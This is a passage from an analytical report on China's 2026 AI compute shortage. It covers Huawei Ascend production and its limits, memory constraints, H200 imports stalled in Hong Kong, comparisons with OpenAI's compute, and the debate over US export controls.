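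The researcher Erich Grunewald thinks the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. In the month before the US restricted sales in December 2024, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million HBM chips from Samsung. If each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, needs eight, the stockpile would be enough for about 875,000 Ascends.

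China can't yet replace that stockpile with its own memory. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November 2026, according to Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei sells Ascend chips with own-brand HBM but hasn't named the manufacturer. The most likely large supplier is CXMT, China's leading memory maker. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* says CXMT faces somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC but still can't buy EUV machines or some other advanced tools. Grunewald expects Chinese chip production to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT expands.

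### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 in 2025. Its 2026 target was about 750,000 of a new chip, the 950PR. Huawei expected demand to exceed that, and the chip's price had risen about 20% by May.

The 950DT, a version with faster and larger memory, is scarcer. Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei would make only a few hundred thousand in 2026 because it was short of advanced memory and other parts. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them.

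In the unconfirmed transcript of his investor meeting, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says he asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. He expected the constraint to last about three years. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei sold more to bigger internet companies.

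Huawei's output is smaller in H100 equivalents (H100e) than in number of chips. Huawei gives the 950DT a peak speed of 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. That makes it equal to about half an H100e. If the 950PR is about as fast, 750,000 of them equal roughly 380,000 H100e. China already had about 700,000 H100e of Huawei chips at the end of 2025, so a full year's output would increase that stock by just over half.

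### Why rated speed overstates what an Ascend can do

Even these figures may be generous. By its specifications, the 910C has 76% of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek measured about 60% in its tests. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference repeatedly told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international chips, and one rated them "less than H100".

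Memory speed is part of the problem. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, so a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. The 950DT's memory can move 4 terabytes a second, which is faster than an H100's but half as fast as that of Nvidia's B200. The 950DT may therefore be more useful for serving users than its H100e rating suggests. But Huawei can make relatively few of them, and the more common 950PR has slower memory.

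Links between chips matter more in training, because the chips must constantly exchange results. Blablová and Rahman found in 2025 that Huawei's own network for linking 910Cs had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. Huawei has since improved its links and says those of the 950DT can carry up to 2 terabytes a second, but the specified speed doesn't guarantee that thousands of chips will work together smoothly.

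Software is probably the hardest part to improve quickly. Nvidia introduced CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, 12 years before Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN. Developers describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training code to CANN, but the labs' own engineers have to spend time on this too.

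Estimates of how many Ascends it takes to replace an Nvidia chip vary widely. In the transcript, Liang says that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip, so a very large model, for example, would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. As OKDiario's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* points out, he doesn't say what kind of work he is comparing. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) cites Chinese media reports that treat one Ascend 950 as equal to one H100 or H200. That seems too generous for a chip with half the peak speed. The official ratings imply a ratio of about five to one, which is close to Liang's.

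Huawei links many weaker chips into one large system. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, which share memory addresses so that software can treat them almost as one computer. The full system fills 160 cabinets, yet its rated speed equals that of only about 4,100 Nvidia H100s or 1,600 B300s. Graylin thinks this is an expensive but workable way to speed up training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer. This seems right, since linking slow chips doesn't make any of them cheaper to run. Triolo, however, thinks the design should also suit high-volume inference.

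### What labs have trained on Ascend, and what they only run on it

DeepSeek uses Huawei's Ascend chips mostly to run models rather than train them. Huawei's systems could run V4 on the day it came out, but DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips.

Reports conflict on DeepSeek's plans to train on Chinese chips. Bloomberg says the company doesn't currently plan to train on the 950DTs it has ordered. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* says Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority, and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering chips for it no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026. Both reports could be right if DeepSeek is waiting for a different batch of chips, or if it plans to start with experiments and smaller runs.

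Triolo says Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. The company has also completed a data centre designed for Chinese-made chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*.

### The Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong

Licensed imports could have helped much sooner. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's inventory, at about $27,000 each, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). By May the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but the buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small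 quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

Beijing relented slightly in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Goel says in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that regulators wanted leading developers to be able to keep training cutting-edge models. But China's state planning agency still had to approve every purchase, and regulators told companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 H200s would need roughly 625 megawatts of power, more than the total capacity of Hong Kong's data centres.

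CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by early November about 600,000 H200s had accumulated in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That is about 89,000 chips at $27,000 each, and some of those may never have left Hong Kong.

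The Chinese government was the main obstacle to H200 imports for most of 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have increased the compute inside China by about a third. Officials seem to have accepted a worse shortage for now to protect Chinese chipmakers, though they also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200.

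But the US is still responsible for much of the shortage. Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell chips in China, and American rules also limit access to the machines and memory that Huawei's suppliers need. Beijing's refusal of H200s shows that it is willing to give up some compute for self-reliance, not that Chinese labs have enough.

Prices suggest that Chinese-made chips and licensed imports are not ending the shortage. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, four times the licensed price, though it includes the rest of the server. Companies that were mainly short of money wouldn't support such prices, so this is good evidence that chips are currently scarcer than money.

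Chinese companies are also buying weaker Nvidia chips that don't need a licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5–10% of the orders, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Deliveries should start in early 2027 (NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*). Beijing could still block them. It has already told companies to cancel orders for a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D (The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*).

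### China's new supply compared with OpenAI's

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total to nearly 7 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Nobody has yet published an estimate of OpenAI's total at the end of 2026.

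Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, not counting rented chips. That is 0.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.5 million. He expected H200s to make up about 60% of the total, but most of them never arrived. The table shows his forecast, what remains without the H200s, and an update using later figures where they exist.

| New compute in China in 2026 (million H100e) | Forecast | Forecast without H200s | Updated |
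|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 0.49 | 0 | up to 0.09 |
| Ascends made in China | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 (still a forecast) |
| Total | 0.81 | 0.32 | about 0.6 |

The Ascend figure in the last column assumes that Huawei meets its target of 750,000 chips. The table leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, and it isn't clear whether Huawei's target includes the 950DT. But even if Huawei also made 200,000 950DTs and the smaller companies together matched the 950PR's output, the total would rise only to about 1.1 million, about a fifth of what OpenAI was on course to add.

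At the end of 2025, OpenAI and China had about the same amount of compute, excluding chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. A year later, OpenAI would have about 6.8 million H100e and China about 2.4 million, so the comparison in Williams's subtitle would greatly understate OpenAI's position. Even if Beijing admitted all 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, China would have less than half as much compute as OpenAI. If the leading Chinese labs' disadvantage also tripled, the lag formula suggests they would eventually fall another five or six months behind.

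China may do better in 2027. Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, and says each generation roughly doubles computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips that year, twice its 2026 target, and each counts as one H100e, it would add about four times as much computing power as in 2026.

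OpenAI forecasts internally that its data centres will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If they have 12 gigawatts and are as efficient as a GB200, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 14.5 million H100s, nearly 8 million more than a year earlier. The gap would keep widening, with OpenAI having nearly four times as much compute as there was inside China, up from nearly three times a year earlier.

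### Whether the controls are speeding up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls can point to Huawei's growth. The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, at least 60% more than in 2025. The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about making advanced chips in China. Chinese companies now have little choice but to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, and their orders help fund the development of better ones.

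In December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended H200 sales by arguing that they would discourage Huawei and others from trying harder to catch up with Nvidia, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Beijing seems to agree with him, since it has kept the chips out. But that defeats the policy, because H200s can't take customers from Huawei if they can't enter China.

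Supporters of the controls compare China's output with America's. Chris McGuire, who opposed the H200 sales, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues more modestly that controls can slow Huawei and SMIC but not stop them. Graylin notes that supporters also cite congressional projections that China will make chips equivalent to the H200 in 2028, which suggests the policy is buying time.

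The export controls have probably made China's chip industry grow faster than it would have with unlimited Nvidia imports, but they have also denied it the tools it needs to grow faster still. The most important measure for AI labs is how many chips they can use compared with their American rivals, and by that measure China lost ground in 2026.

### Why 2027 could be critical

Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" because it should show whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs with performance close to that of leading Western developers. The full Atlas 950 and DeepSeek's training chips are due around the turn of the year, and the 960DT soon after. The limits on overseas rental give labs a stronger reason to try Chinese hardware.

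Long training runs are difficult because one faulty chip can stop a whole cluster, which then has to restart from its last saved copy of the model. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips will have a failure about every five hours, and a cluster of 50,000 about every 53 minutes. A lab that needs four Ascends to replace one Nvidia chip will therefore have four times as many failures, even if the Ascends are as reliable.

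For this reason, Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to move to Ascend gradually, starting with inference, post-training and spare capacity. They would move their main pretraining runs only once the 950 had proved reliable or their supply of Nvidia chips had become too uncertain. He said this in the summer, before the US restricted overseas rental. Moonshot's plan to ask Chinese chipmakers about training suggests that its supply of Nvidia chips may already be that uncertain.

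Kyle Chan proposes judging progress by the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. One strong candidate is LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. Meituan said it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips but did not name the manufacturer. Training used over 35 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so Chinese chips can already handle a very large training run.

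Meituan says LongCat-2.0 matches Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released four months earlier, according to CNA's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. But while LongCat beats both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on two software tests, it trails them on science, mathematics and following instructions, in some cases by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. The evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's in training would be stronger if DeepSeek or Moonshot trained a flagship model only on Huawei's Ascend chips and it was no more than eight months behind on private tests.

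Even that wouldn't end the shortage unless Huawei could supply many labs at once. Huawei's chip target for 2026 would be enough for 15 clusters the size of Meituan's, but only if none of the chips were used to run models for users.
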